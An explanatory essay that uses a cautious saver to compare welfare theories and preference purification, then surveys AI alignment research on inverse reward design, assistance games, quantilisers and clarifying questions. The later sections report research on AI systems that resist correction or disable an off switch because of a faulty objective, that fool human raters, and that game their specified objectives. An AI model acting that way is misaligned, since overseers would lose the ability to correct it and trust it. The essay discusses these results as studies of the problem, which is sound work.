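Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, rejects the version that treats pleasure as one distinctive feeling, because satisfying a thirst and reading a tragedy have no such feeling in common. A better version counts an experience as good to the extent that the person wants it while having it. In an extreme case Parfit takes from James Griffin, Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On this version, thinking clearly was better for Freud even though it was painful.

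A hedonist would compare 25 years of peace of mind with the pleasures that another £23,500 could buy in retirement. If falling markets would give the saver many sleepless nights, cash could easily be the better choice. But deception is a problem for hedonism. Suppose the adviser secretly puts the money into stocks and sends false statements showing a steady cash balance. If the stocks do well and the saver never finds out, the saver gets both the peace of mind and the money, so a hedonist has to conclude that the fraud was good for the saver.

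Desire theories avoid this conclusion because they count what happens as well as how it feels. On the simplest version, your life goes better whenever any of your desires is fulfilled. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The simplest version implies that the stranger's later recovery improves your life even if you never hear of it, but it hardly seems to. Parfit therefore considers a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, an exile who wanted above all to be a good parent has a worse life if their mistakes ruin their children's lives, even if the exile never finds out.

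The saver wants to keep everything in cash but presumably also wants a comfortable retirement. Adding up satisfied desires is an odd way to weigh the two. If the saver wants every morning to see an unchanged balance, cash will satisfy about 9,100 such desires by the age of 65. If each has a strength of 1 and the desire for a comfortable retirement has a strength of 5,000, the total is higher for cash.

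Parfit's main objection to adding up desires is the case of a harmless but addictive drug. Someone offers to inject you with it, and you will then wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. The doses are free and bring no pleasure or pain. If desires are simply added up, the addiction makes your life better, because satisfying these strong daily desires outweighs your wish not to be an addict. An objective based on that sum would reward a company for creating cravings and then feeding them, as optimising for engagement does with content that leaves people wanting more. Parfit finds it more plausible to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, and you would prefer a life without the drug. An adviser would likewise do better to ask which life a saver would prefer as a whole, though the saver may still prefer one with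 only cash.

Even a global preference can rest on a false belief, for example that cash cannot lose value. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would want if they accurately foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of each option. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what this informed self would want for the actual, less informed one. A fully informed version of the saver, who had lost all fear of markets, might put 62% of their own money in stocks. But they might recommend 20%, or even cash, to the actual saver, knowing that the actual saver would lie awake and sell after the first bad year.

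Sidgwick himself gave up the definition because a well-informed person can still want something absurd. Parfit repeats John Rawls's example of a man who could do important work in mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. Similarly, a fully informed saver might go without heating in old age for the satisfaction of keeping their savings intact. On the informed-desire account, that would be the best life for the saver. A defender could reply that real people who knew the facts would never want such things, but Parfit considers this inadequate because it admits that the theory would give the wrong answer if someone did.

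Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. Things that are bad for people might include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. Cash and stocks would not appear on such a list, so the saver's money matters only for what it makes possible. If the saver keeps it in cash and so cannot afford to visit their grandchildren, the plan harms them even if they say they don't mind. But an adviser who tricked them into buying stocks would harm them too.

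Hedonists ask whether knowledge would be good for someone who didn't enjoy it and didn't want it to continue. Parfit suggests that hedonists and their opponents may each have seen half of the truth, and that what is good for people is doing worthwhile things they strongly want to do. On that view, more money would do little good for a saver who had no interest in anything it could buy.

Parfit does not choose among these theories. In practice they often agree, because people tend to want and enjoy things that belong on any sensible list. An adviser needs different information to apply each one. The adviser can ask how the saver feels and what they want, but can only guess what they would want with full information. An adviser who uses a list of goods has to defend it, and the saver may reject that defence.

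### The search for true preferences

Economists have usually avoided this debate by letting people's choices define what is good for them, but this works only if the choices are consistent. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and named a price for selling it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) points out that the difference seems irrational, but that the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

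The saver could be just as inconsistent. Suppose a loss matters twice as much to them as a gain of the same size. If they put the whole £40,000 in stocks for a year, the possible gains over cash, weighted by their probabilities, come to about £3,740, and the possible losses to £2,140. The gains are only 1.75 times the losses, so the saver prefers cash. Over 25 years, the gains are about 19 times the losses, so the same saver would choose stocks if the adviser showed them only the 25-year results.

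Many behavioural economists would treat one of these choices as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen without that mistake. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In their book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

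Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a way to do this with numbers. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. The doctor fits a model to those answers that includes psychological biases, such as the extra weight on losses, then removes them and chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest. For the saver, this would mean changing the weight on losses from 2 to 1 and recommending stocks, regardless of how the adviser had presented the results.

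Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a working version of an article published the next year, avoid any claim about what people truly want. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. Roughly,

x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

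If x P* y, the planner can conclude that x is better for the person. Otherwise the planner must treat the choices as ambiguous. The table applies this to the saver. The ancillary condition is how the adviser presents the results.

| Options | Choice after seeing one-year results | Choice after seeing 25-year results | Better for the saver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at 3% or cash at 2% | Cash at 3% | Cash at 3% | Cash at 3% |
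| Cash at 3% or a stock fund | Cash at 3% | Stock fund | Ambiguous |
| The stock fund or the same fund with higher fees | Cheaper fund | Cheaper fund | Cheaper fund |

An analyst can settle the middle row by excluding one of the two choices, for instance because the one-year results misled the saver. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but warn that choices alone cannot justify them. Their example is someone who picks one thing in advance and another when the moment comes, as people with present bias do. Some would trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because the person fully appreciated the reward only then.

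Bernheim and Rangel also suggest a useful test for separating options from conditions. A feature is a condition if it matters only during the choice, and part of the option if the person will experience it afterwards. One-year results that the saver sees only in a brochure are a condition. But if a statement will arrive every year for 25 years and the saver will dread it, the dread is part of owning stocks, and an adviser who removed it as a bias would be leaving out a real drawback.

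Infante and colleagues argue against the idea that each person contains an error-free chooser whose preferences economists can discover. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Someone who buys the same electricity on a more expensive tariff makes a mistake, because the cheaper tariff is better by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. A saver who takes 2% on cash when 3% is available makes the same kind of mistake.

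Other choices have no such standard. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, an enormous memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But no known argument shows that these facts must determine a single ranking. If they do not, SuperReasoner makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, so even his choices can depend on the display.

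A perfect reasoner in the saver's position would know that an all-stock portfolio returns less than cash in about 41% of single years and 25% of 25-year periods, but might still be unable to tell from those figures how much money a quiet life is worth.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner chooser if it relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on the process of reasoning. This seems to answer the psychological objection, but there is often more than one way to make attitudes fit. The statistician Leonard Savage, for example, found that he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences are inconsistent under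 Savage's own theory, which does not determine which one to give up. Likewise, a consistent saver would not change their mind with the presentation, but could settle on either cash or stocks.

### Preferences that adapt and change

A preference can be stable and consistent but still be a poor guide to welfare. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship often learn to want little, because constant disappointment is hard to bear. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only about one in forty widows, although there was little reason to think the widows were healthier.

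If welfare were measured by satisfaction, these widows would count as well off, and the cheapest way to help poor people would be to lower their expectations. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, which brings her version close to an objective list theory, while Sen declined to fix one. Sen illustrates the idea by contrasting someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go hungry, but only the first could have eaten. Two savers with £40,000 in cash can differ in the same way, if one has considered stocks and turned them down while the other grew up believing that investing was for richer people.

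People who become disabled or grow old often find new things to value, though, and it would be insulting to treat their contentment as distorted. When a saver's wishes are modest, there is therefore reason to ask how they arose, but not enough reason to dismiss them.

Choices can also change what people value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses decisions such as having a child. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming a parent may change the preferences they would use to judge it. Paul suggests that such a choice depends on whether the person wants to discover that new life and who they would become.

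Investing is a milder case. Suppose the saver now rates a life with cash at 8 and a life with stocks at 5. After five years in the market, they might be used to its falls and rate cash at 5 and stocks at 8. Parfit considers a similar case, in which a person would be glad afterwards whether they went to a party or stayed at home with *King Lear*. If they would be mildly glad to have gone out but very glad to have stayed in, he thinks the evening at home is better for them. The saver would be equally glad either way, so comparing the strength of the preferences does not show which choice is better.

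Going by the later preferences is also dangerous, because an adviser who could persuade clients to like whatever they got would always have their approval. The saver could learn something about their future reactions by putting £1,000 in stocks for a few years, but someone deciding whether to have a child cannot try it first.

### Overriding a wish and respecting it

There are serious reasons to override the saver's wish to hold cash. If the saver has misunderstood inflation, keeping them out of cash would serve their own goals. The cost of holding cash also builds up so slowly that they may notice it only when they retire and have no time left to recover. The person who will suffer most is the saver at 80, who has no say in the decision today.

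John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a competent adult's own good is never sufficient reason to force them to do something. Other people may reason or plead with them, but must leave the decision to them. Mill thought that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances best, and that choosing one's own way of life is part of living well. He allowed seizing a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they do not want to fall into the river. An adviser, however, has time to warn the saver. By the earlier formula, a year in cash costs a client with a γ of 2 the equivalent of £494, so staying in cash for several months while the adviser explains would cost them little.

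Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism is a compromise. A cafeteria director has to put some food at the front of the counter, and whatever is there sells better. Thaler and Sunstein argue that since no arrangement is neutral, the director should choose one that makes customers better off by their own judgment, while leaving every option available. A pension provider could similarly put new savers into a stock fund and let them switch to cash with a single form.

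This can help people who have never thought about the matter, but a saver who insists on cash would fill in the form. The provider could influence that saver only by making the form harder to complete, which would reduce the freedom that Thaler and Sunstein want to protect. Hausman and Brynn Welch object that any influence other than rational persuasion leaves people with less control over their decisions. The phrase "as judged by themselves" is also unclear when the saver's judgement depends on whether the adviser shows results for one year or for 25.

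Robert Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, abandons the goal of satisfying true preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want, even if they later change their minds. On this view, the saver needs cheap cash accounts and stock funds, and the freedom to move between them. This helps a regulator design a market more than it helps an adviser answer the saver who asks what to do.

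It seems best for the adviser to correct any false beliefs this saver holds, show the results over both one year and 25 years, and then accept the saver's decision, even if the reasons for it are unpersuasive to the adviser. The argument for overriding the decision would be much stronger if dementia prevented the saver from understanding the explanation.

### What an AI adviser should aim at

AI researchers face the same choice when they decide what a system should try to satisfy. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the field relies too heavily on preferences. They criticise four common assumptions:

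- People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

One of their complaints is that a single utility number hides the reasons and values from which people construct their preferences. The saver values both security and a comfortable old age, and may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. A system could instead score security and growth separately. Cash at 3% might score 10 for security and 3 for growth, cash at 2% might score 10 and 2, and a stock fund might score 5 and 8. The 3% account beats the 2% account, but neither the 3% account nor the stock fund beats the other, so the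 system would have to present both to the saver instead of calculating a winner.

A standard argument for a complete ranking is that people without one can be exploited. The saver has no preference between the 3% account and the stock fund, or between the stock fund and the 2% account. They might therefore swap the 3% account for the stock fund, then the stock fund for the 2% account, and end up with a worse version of what they had. Tan and colleagues maintain that agents can avoid exploitation without ranking everything. For example, the saver could refuse any option that is worse than one they have already given up.

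Tan and colleagues also argue that preferences are a poor target because they change over time and conflict across situations. They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a narrower system would follow criteria specific to its task. Like a good human adviser, an AI financial adviser would ask the saver why they want cash, explain what it may cost them and do as they decide.

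A defender of preferences could reply that the standards of a role must come from somewhere, most obviously from what people want from their advisers. Negotiated standards may also favour whoever has most influence over the negotiation. For example, a committee of fund managers might well decide that a good adviser never recommends cash. Tan and colleagues describe their work as a broad review that does not try to prove a single thesis. Their proposal is most convincing about how an adviser should behave, since honesty and explanation do not depend on a theory of welfare. It is less helpful for deciding whether a client with no firm view should hold 20% or 60% in stocks.

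AI companies have already written standards of this sort. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith write that to be helpful, the company's Claude models should consider a person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards for an answer, autonomy and well-being. The saver's immediate desire is a good cash account and the final goal is a secure retirement, so Claude should mention that inflation could undermine the plan.

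Anthropic clearly favours autonomy when a choice mainly affects the person making it. If someone decides on a risky personal venture, Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. Askell and Carlsmith hold that a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. Claude should also avoid persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses, so it should not frighten the saver into buying stocks.

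Well-being in this document means a person's long-term flourishing. Anthropic wants Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what is good for someone rather than impose its own idea. According to that wisdom, flattery and fostering isolation are corrosive, and moralising is disrespectful. This resembles a short objective list. Elsewhere, Askell and Carlsmith come closer to the informed-desire account, for instance by accepting a person's reliance on Claude if that person would endorse it on reflection.

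On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's guidelines, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. A model that remembered the saver's fear of poverty in old age could therefore point out that the cash plan makes such poverty more likely.

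In explaining an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It said models should follow a chain of command that includes the company, developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. OpenAI justified this partly by the value it places on human autonomy. On that reasoning, a model should not move the saver's money into stocks just because it calculates that the saver would be better off.

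Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026). Written guidelines may also give models little help with difficult cases. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that several considerations already make the answers to many of its new examples obvious. A saver who understands the costs and still wants cash is a fairly easy case under either company's guidelines. A harder case is a saver who wanted stocks a month ago, asks for cash after a crash and cannot explain the change.

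## Designing systems that ask, or that optimise less

Suppose plan A is worth 10 units of utility to nine clients in ten and −30 to the tenth, while plan B is worth 4 to everyone. An adviser who cannot tell the clients apart does best on average with plan A, which is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6,

but harms the tenth client. If one accurate question reveals which kind of client this is, the adviser can give plan A to the nine and plan B to the tenth. The average rises to

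0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4,

so the question is worth 3.4. The adviser should ask it if it costs the client less than that in time and trouble.

The value of asking depends on p, the share of clients whom plan A harms. While plan A has the higher average, the question is worth 34p, because each of those clients gains 34 by avoiding it. Once p is above 15%, plan B has the higher average, and the question helps the other clients, who each gain 6 from getting plan A instead. The question is worth most (5.1) when p is 15% and the adviser has no reason to prefer either plan. It is worth nothing if every answer leads to the same plan. For example, if plan A were worth 5 to the tenth client, it would be better for everybody.

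Wrong answers make a question less valuable. If both kinds of client answer correctly 90% of the time, the question is worth 2.5. If they answer correctly less than about 61% of the time, the adviser should ignore the answer and recommend plan A. Bakshi and colleagues' scripted clarifying question worked so well partly because the client's reply was always clear.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

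An AI system has a reason to ask only if it treats its objective as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes doing this by treating the designer's written objective as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In the paper's main example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her objective on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later comes across lava, which the objective does not penalise. If it takes the objective literally, it will drive straight through the lava. But an objective that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the tests are not evidence that the engineer is indifferent to lava.

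The method starts with a list of possible true objectives and a probability for each. It then works out how good the stated objective's behaviour in the test situations would be according to each one. The probability that a designer with a given true objective would write the stated one is proportional to

e^(β × V),

where V is the true value of that behaviour and β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. Bayes's rule then gives new probabilities for the true objectives.

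Suppose a firm tests an AI adviser on clients who have no large payments coming up, and chooses to give it a growth objective rather than a cautious one. The firm might truly want growth alone, growth without missed payments, or caution. In the tests, the growth objective scores 10 for a firm that wants either kind of growth and 6 for one that wants caution, and the cautious objective scores the reverse. If the three possibilities start out equally likely and β, which sets how reliably the firm picks the higher-scoring objective, is 0.5, the firm's choice lowers the probability that it wants caution from 33% to 6%. The probability of each kind of growth rises to 47%. The tests do not show which kind the firm wants, so the adviser has good reason to doubt its objective when it meets a client with a £35,000 house deposit to pay.

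The adviser must then decide how to act despite its doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over several possible objectives is the same as following one average objective. If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average value is zero and the robot drives through. They therefore had the robot choose the route that did best under the worst plausible objective. In simulations, this robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that followed its stated objective literally, even when the designer had not given it a lava detector. It performed worse when software first sorted everything it saw into dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like a target. A client questionnaire with no space for a house deposit could mislead a financial adviser in the same way.

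Planning for the worst is also a disadvantage when the unfamiliar thing is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold too. An adviser that had never come across employer pension contributions might steer clients away from them, and the clients would miss out on that money.

The result also depends on the starting point for comparison. Suppose plan A is worth 10 under one possible objective and −30 under another, while plan B is worth 4 under both. The cautious rule selects plan B because its worst case is better. But if the client already has plan A and the adviser measures only changes from it, keeping plan A scores 0 under both objectives, while switching to plan B scores −6 under the first. The cautious rule then selects plan A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several starting points, and the best in their simulations was the typical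 behaviour on the original test maps. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of the solution.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system work towards the same goal, but at first only the person knows what it is. Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell's group in 2016 introduced the idea under other names. In each round:

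1. The person does something, knowing the goal.
2. The system updates the probability of each possible goal, according to how likely the person would be to act this way if that were the goal.
3. The system acts, taking into account both the immediate benefit and what it might learn.

In an assistance game, the person and the system receive the same score, which depends on the person's true goal, so the system gains nothing by only looking helpful. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, contrast this with training on human ratings, which can reward a system for fooling the people who rate it.

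Suppose a client asks how soon they could withdraw their money. Of the clients whom plan A would harm, 80% ask this, compared with 20% of the others. The probability that plan A would harm this client therefore rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%.

Plan A is now worth −2.3 on average, so plan B becomes the default, and a direct question about upcoming payments is worth 4.2. If the client doesn't ask about withdrawals, the probability falls to 2.7%, and the direct question is worth only 0.9. A system that subtracted 2 for the client's time would therefore ask the question only if the client had asked about withdrawals.

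People can also act to inform the system. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes, and the next block can go on the side or on top. A person who knows the robot is learning can choose a block that fits only one shape. What an action reveals therefore depends on what the person would have done if they had wanted something else.

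Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in the video game Minecraft, in which the assistant helps a player build a house without seeing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player has in mind. An assistant trained with a standard method barely helped, because most of its early guesses were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the house and the player's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan what the assistant does.

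The new assistant cut the number of building actions a simulated player needed from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut it only to 241. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

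Mistakes are easier to correct when building a house in Minecraft than when planning for retirement, because the player sees a wrong block at once and can break it. The method also needs an accurate model of how people behave. Simulated players that pursued the goal almost perfectly were poor predictors of real players, and Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by combining recordings of real players with planning. A financial version would need to model clients who procrastinate or panic. Laidlaw and colleagues also outline a way to train LLMs with this method, in which one LLM plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the conversation accomplished it. They have not tested this.

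*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for assistance games that repeat many times. Over time, the person and the assistant achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have achieved. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

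Under their guarantee, the average shortfall from that 63% shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. The assistant in these games learns only by watching what the person does, which would be far too slow for an adviser who sees a client once a year. But a client can also tell the adviser about their plans, such as buying a house.

### When the true goal is not on the list

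Uncertainty about a person's goal only helps if the system considers some goal close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. If every goal the system considers is wrong, more evidence makes it more confident in one of the wrong ones, and it has less and less reason to defer to the person.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses small games to show how a programming error can make a system ignore a person's advice. In one game, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system counts the −50 as +54. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. This leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 across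 all games, which exceeds the largest possible gain of 2.

An off switch does not help if a system with a faulty objective decides whether to obey it, because that objective makes switching off look like a mistake. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But in other versions of the game, the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

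A system can also check whether any goal on its list explains what the person does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm carrying a cup. A person keeps pushing the arm down because they want the cup close to the table, but none of the robot's possible goals involves the distance to the table. An ordinary learning system would pick whichever wrong goal fitted the pushes best. The system in the paper also estimates how well that goal fits, and learns little from the pushes if the fit is poor. An earlier paper from the project, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), reports that this approach greatly reduced unintended learning and did not harm performance when one of the robot's possible goals could explain the correction.

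The check would work for the saver who insists on keeping everything in cash, because no value of γ in the mean-variance rule leads to that choice. But it could fail for the client with £40,000 and a deposit to pay. If that client chose to hold 36% in stocks, their choice would match that of someone with a γ of about 3.5 and no deposit, so the system would detect no problem. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say it gets worse as the list of goals grows, because a longer list can explain almost any single action. Only more varied evidence would expose the mistake. With savings of £400,000, for example, someone with a γ of 3.5 would still want 36% in stocks, but this client might want far more.

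These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. Someone who notices a missing goal can add it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme for updating a proxy, but the check may not reveal that anything is missing. The most dependable protection works regardless of what the system has concluded about the goal. In personal finance, that could mean moving no money until the client approves the plan. Many clients do not recognise a bad plan, however, and this rule would not protect them.

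### Optimising less

A designer who cannot list everything that matters can instead optimise the stated objective less thoroughly. The table shows three ways of doing this for the client with £40,000 and a γ of 2, for whom the formula recommends 62% in stocks. The third column gives the annual cost if the client has no deposit to pay, in which case the formula was right. The last column shows whether the plan would leave £35,000 after stocks fell by 35%.

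| Method | Share in stocks | Annual cost if the formula was right | Protects the deposit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation | 62% | £0 | No |
| Hard constraint (a cap on stocks) | 36% | £88 | Yes |
| Satisficing (any plan with at least 90% of the best score) | 42% to 81% | Up to £49 | No |
| Worst plausible objective (a γ of 4) | 31% | About £120 | Yes |

A hard constraint works here at little cost, but only because somebody knew about the deposit and could work out the cap. Satisficing, which means accepting any option that scores well enough, also costs little. It offers no protection in this case, because it still relies on the faulty score and the whole acceptable range is too risky. Planning for the most cautious plausible client protects this deposit by luck, and would not protect one of £38,000. It would also cost a bolder client, with a γ of 1, £556 a year.

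Quantilisers, proposed by Jessica Taylor in a 2016 paper, are a more systematic way to limit optimisation. A quantiliser ranks a trusted set of actions, such as the plans that human advisers recommend, by the stated objective. It then picks one at random from a chosen top share, such as the top 10%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is probably safe, whereas searching for the most extreme apple might turn up the rotten one.

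Suppose human advisers recommend 100 plans equally often, and the objective scores the plans from 1 to 100. Each plan is worth its score except the top one, which is worth 1,000 less than its score because it can bankrupt the client, a risk the objective doesn't count.

| Plans to choose from | Average score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top plan only | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
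| Top 10% | 95.5 | 100 | −4.5 |
| Top 20% | 90.5 | 50 | 40.5 |
| Top 50% | 75.5 | 20 | 55.5 |
| All plans | 50.5 | 10 | 40.5 |

According to *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the research institute MIRI, a quantiliser that picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted set has an expected cost of at most 1/q times the set's average. The trusted set here has an average hidden cost of 10, so picking from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most 100, wherever the harmful plans are in the ranking. If the objective was right, the client loses only 4.5 points on average by picking from the top 10%, and 24.5 by picking from the top 50%.

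Choosing q and the trusted set is difficult. In this example, the top 10% is too narrow, but a designer who did not know the hidden cost could not tell. If human advisers often recommend expensive funds, a quantiliser will too. MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly in repeated situations. If the adviser picks a new plan from the top 10% every year, the chance of picking the harmful one at least once in 30 years is 96%.

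*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilisers have the best guarantee when there is a limit to how far the stated objective can underrate an action, even if it can overrate one without limit. When only the overrating has a limit, either full optimisation or imitating people has a better guarantee. When neither has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

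Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings of human play. In one, the stated objective rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and full optimisation made it lean forward and fall over. Quantilisers beat full optimisation in all three games. They clearly beat imitation in the hopping game but did slightly worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game where the theory favoured them. These results support optimising less, but not yet quantilisers in particular.

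Researchers disagree about whether such limits are worthwhile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation would probably not be, because it makes a system worse at everything it does. It sees more promise in training that ignores distant outcomes, which gives a system no incentive to develop elaborate long-term schemes. It cites evidence that this can prevent LLM agents from exploiting their objective over several steps when someone also judges whether each step is sensible. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a firm limit on general-purpose AI because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, and passing that point could be irreversible. In the savings example, the stakes are lower and the cap costs £88 a year, so it is much easier to judge whether the protection is worth the money.

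### Training LLMs to ask

Asking has a smaller downside than any of these limits if the client answers, but LLMs seldom ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked important information. To test how LLMs respond, they removed details from complete requests. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user revealed a missing detail only if the LLM asked about it. None of the seven LLMs asked a question in more than 11% of cases, and the larger ones were not consistently better.

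Zhang and colleagues then trained one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask questions. They mapped out many possible conversations in advance, using another LLM to propose several questions at each point. A question scored well if it uncovered missing details and led to a final answer that covered more of what the user wanted. Training made the model more likely to ask the higher-scoring questions. The table shows how often the model asked a question.

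| Version of the model | Very vague requests | Complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training | 91.2% | 5.2% |

When told to ask, the model did so a little under half the time, whether or not information was missing. Training taught it to distinguish these cases. The skill transferred only partly to a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, where the trained model asked 16% of the time, up from 1%. Because the simulated user answered every relevant question and its preferences never changed, Zhang and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound.

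In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) measured whether asking leads to correct answers. They removed details from exam questions, so that a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain might become "a patient" with chest pain. They then trained a small model with penalties for answering too early and for asking about details that were not missing. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. It had obtained every missing detail before giving 68% of its answers, up from 21%.

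On another set of tasks, the trained model answered only 63% of the clear ones without asking a question, down from 100% before training. The percentages for clear tasks are all multiples of one-eighth, so there were probably very few such tasks. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version to correct false claims in questions, like the £25,000 ISA allowance in the Which? test. It had corrected every false claim before giving an answer in 89% of its answers, up from 19%, but it asked at least one unnecessary question in 46% of cases.

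Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 57% accuracy on the incomplete questions although it obtained all the missing details only 12% of the time. Assuming the usual circumstances often works, as plan A does for nine clients in ten. But these tests measure how many details or correct answers a model obtains, not how much harm a wrong guess would do. In Zhang and colleagues' scoring, a user's preferred format can count as much as a house deposit. Training for financial advice would need to give more weight to questions whose answers could prevent a large loss.

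### Memory and privacy

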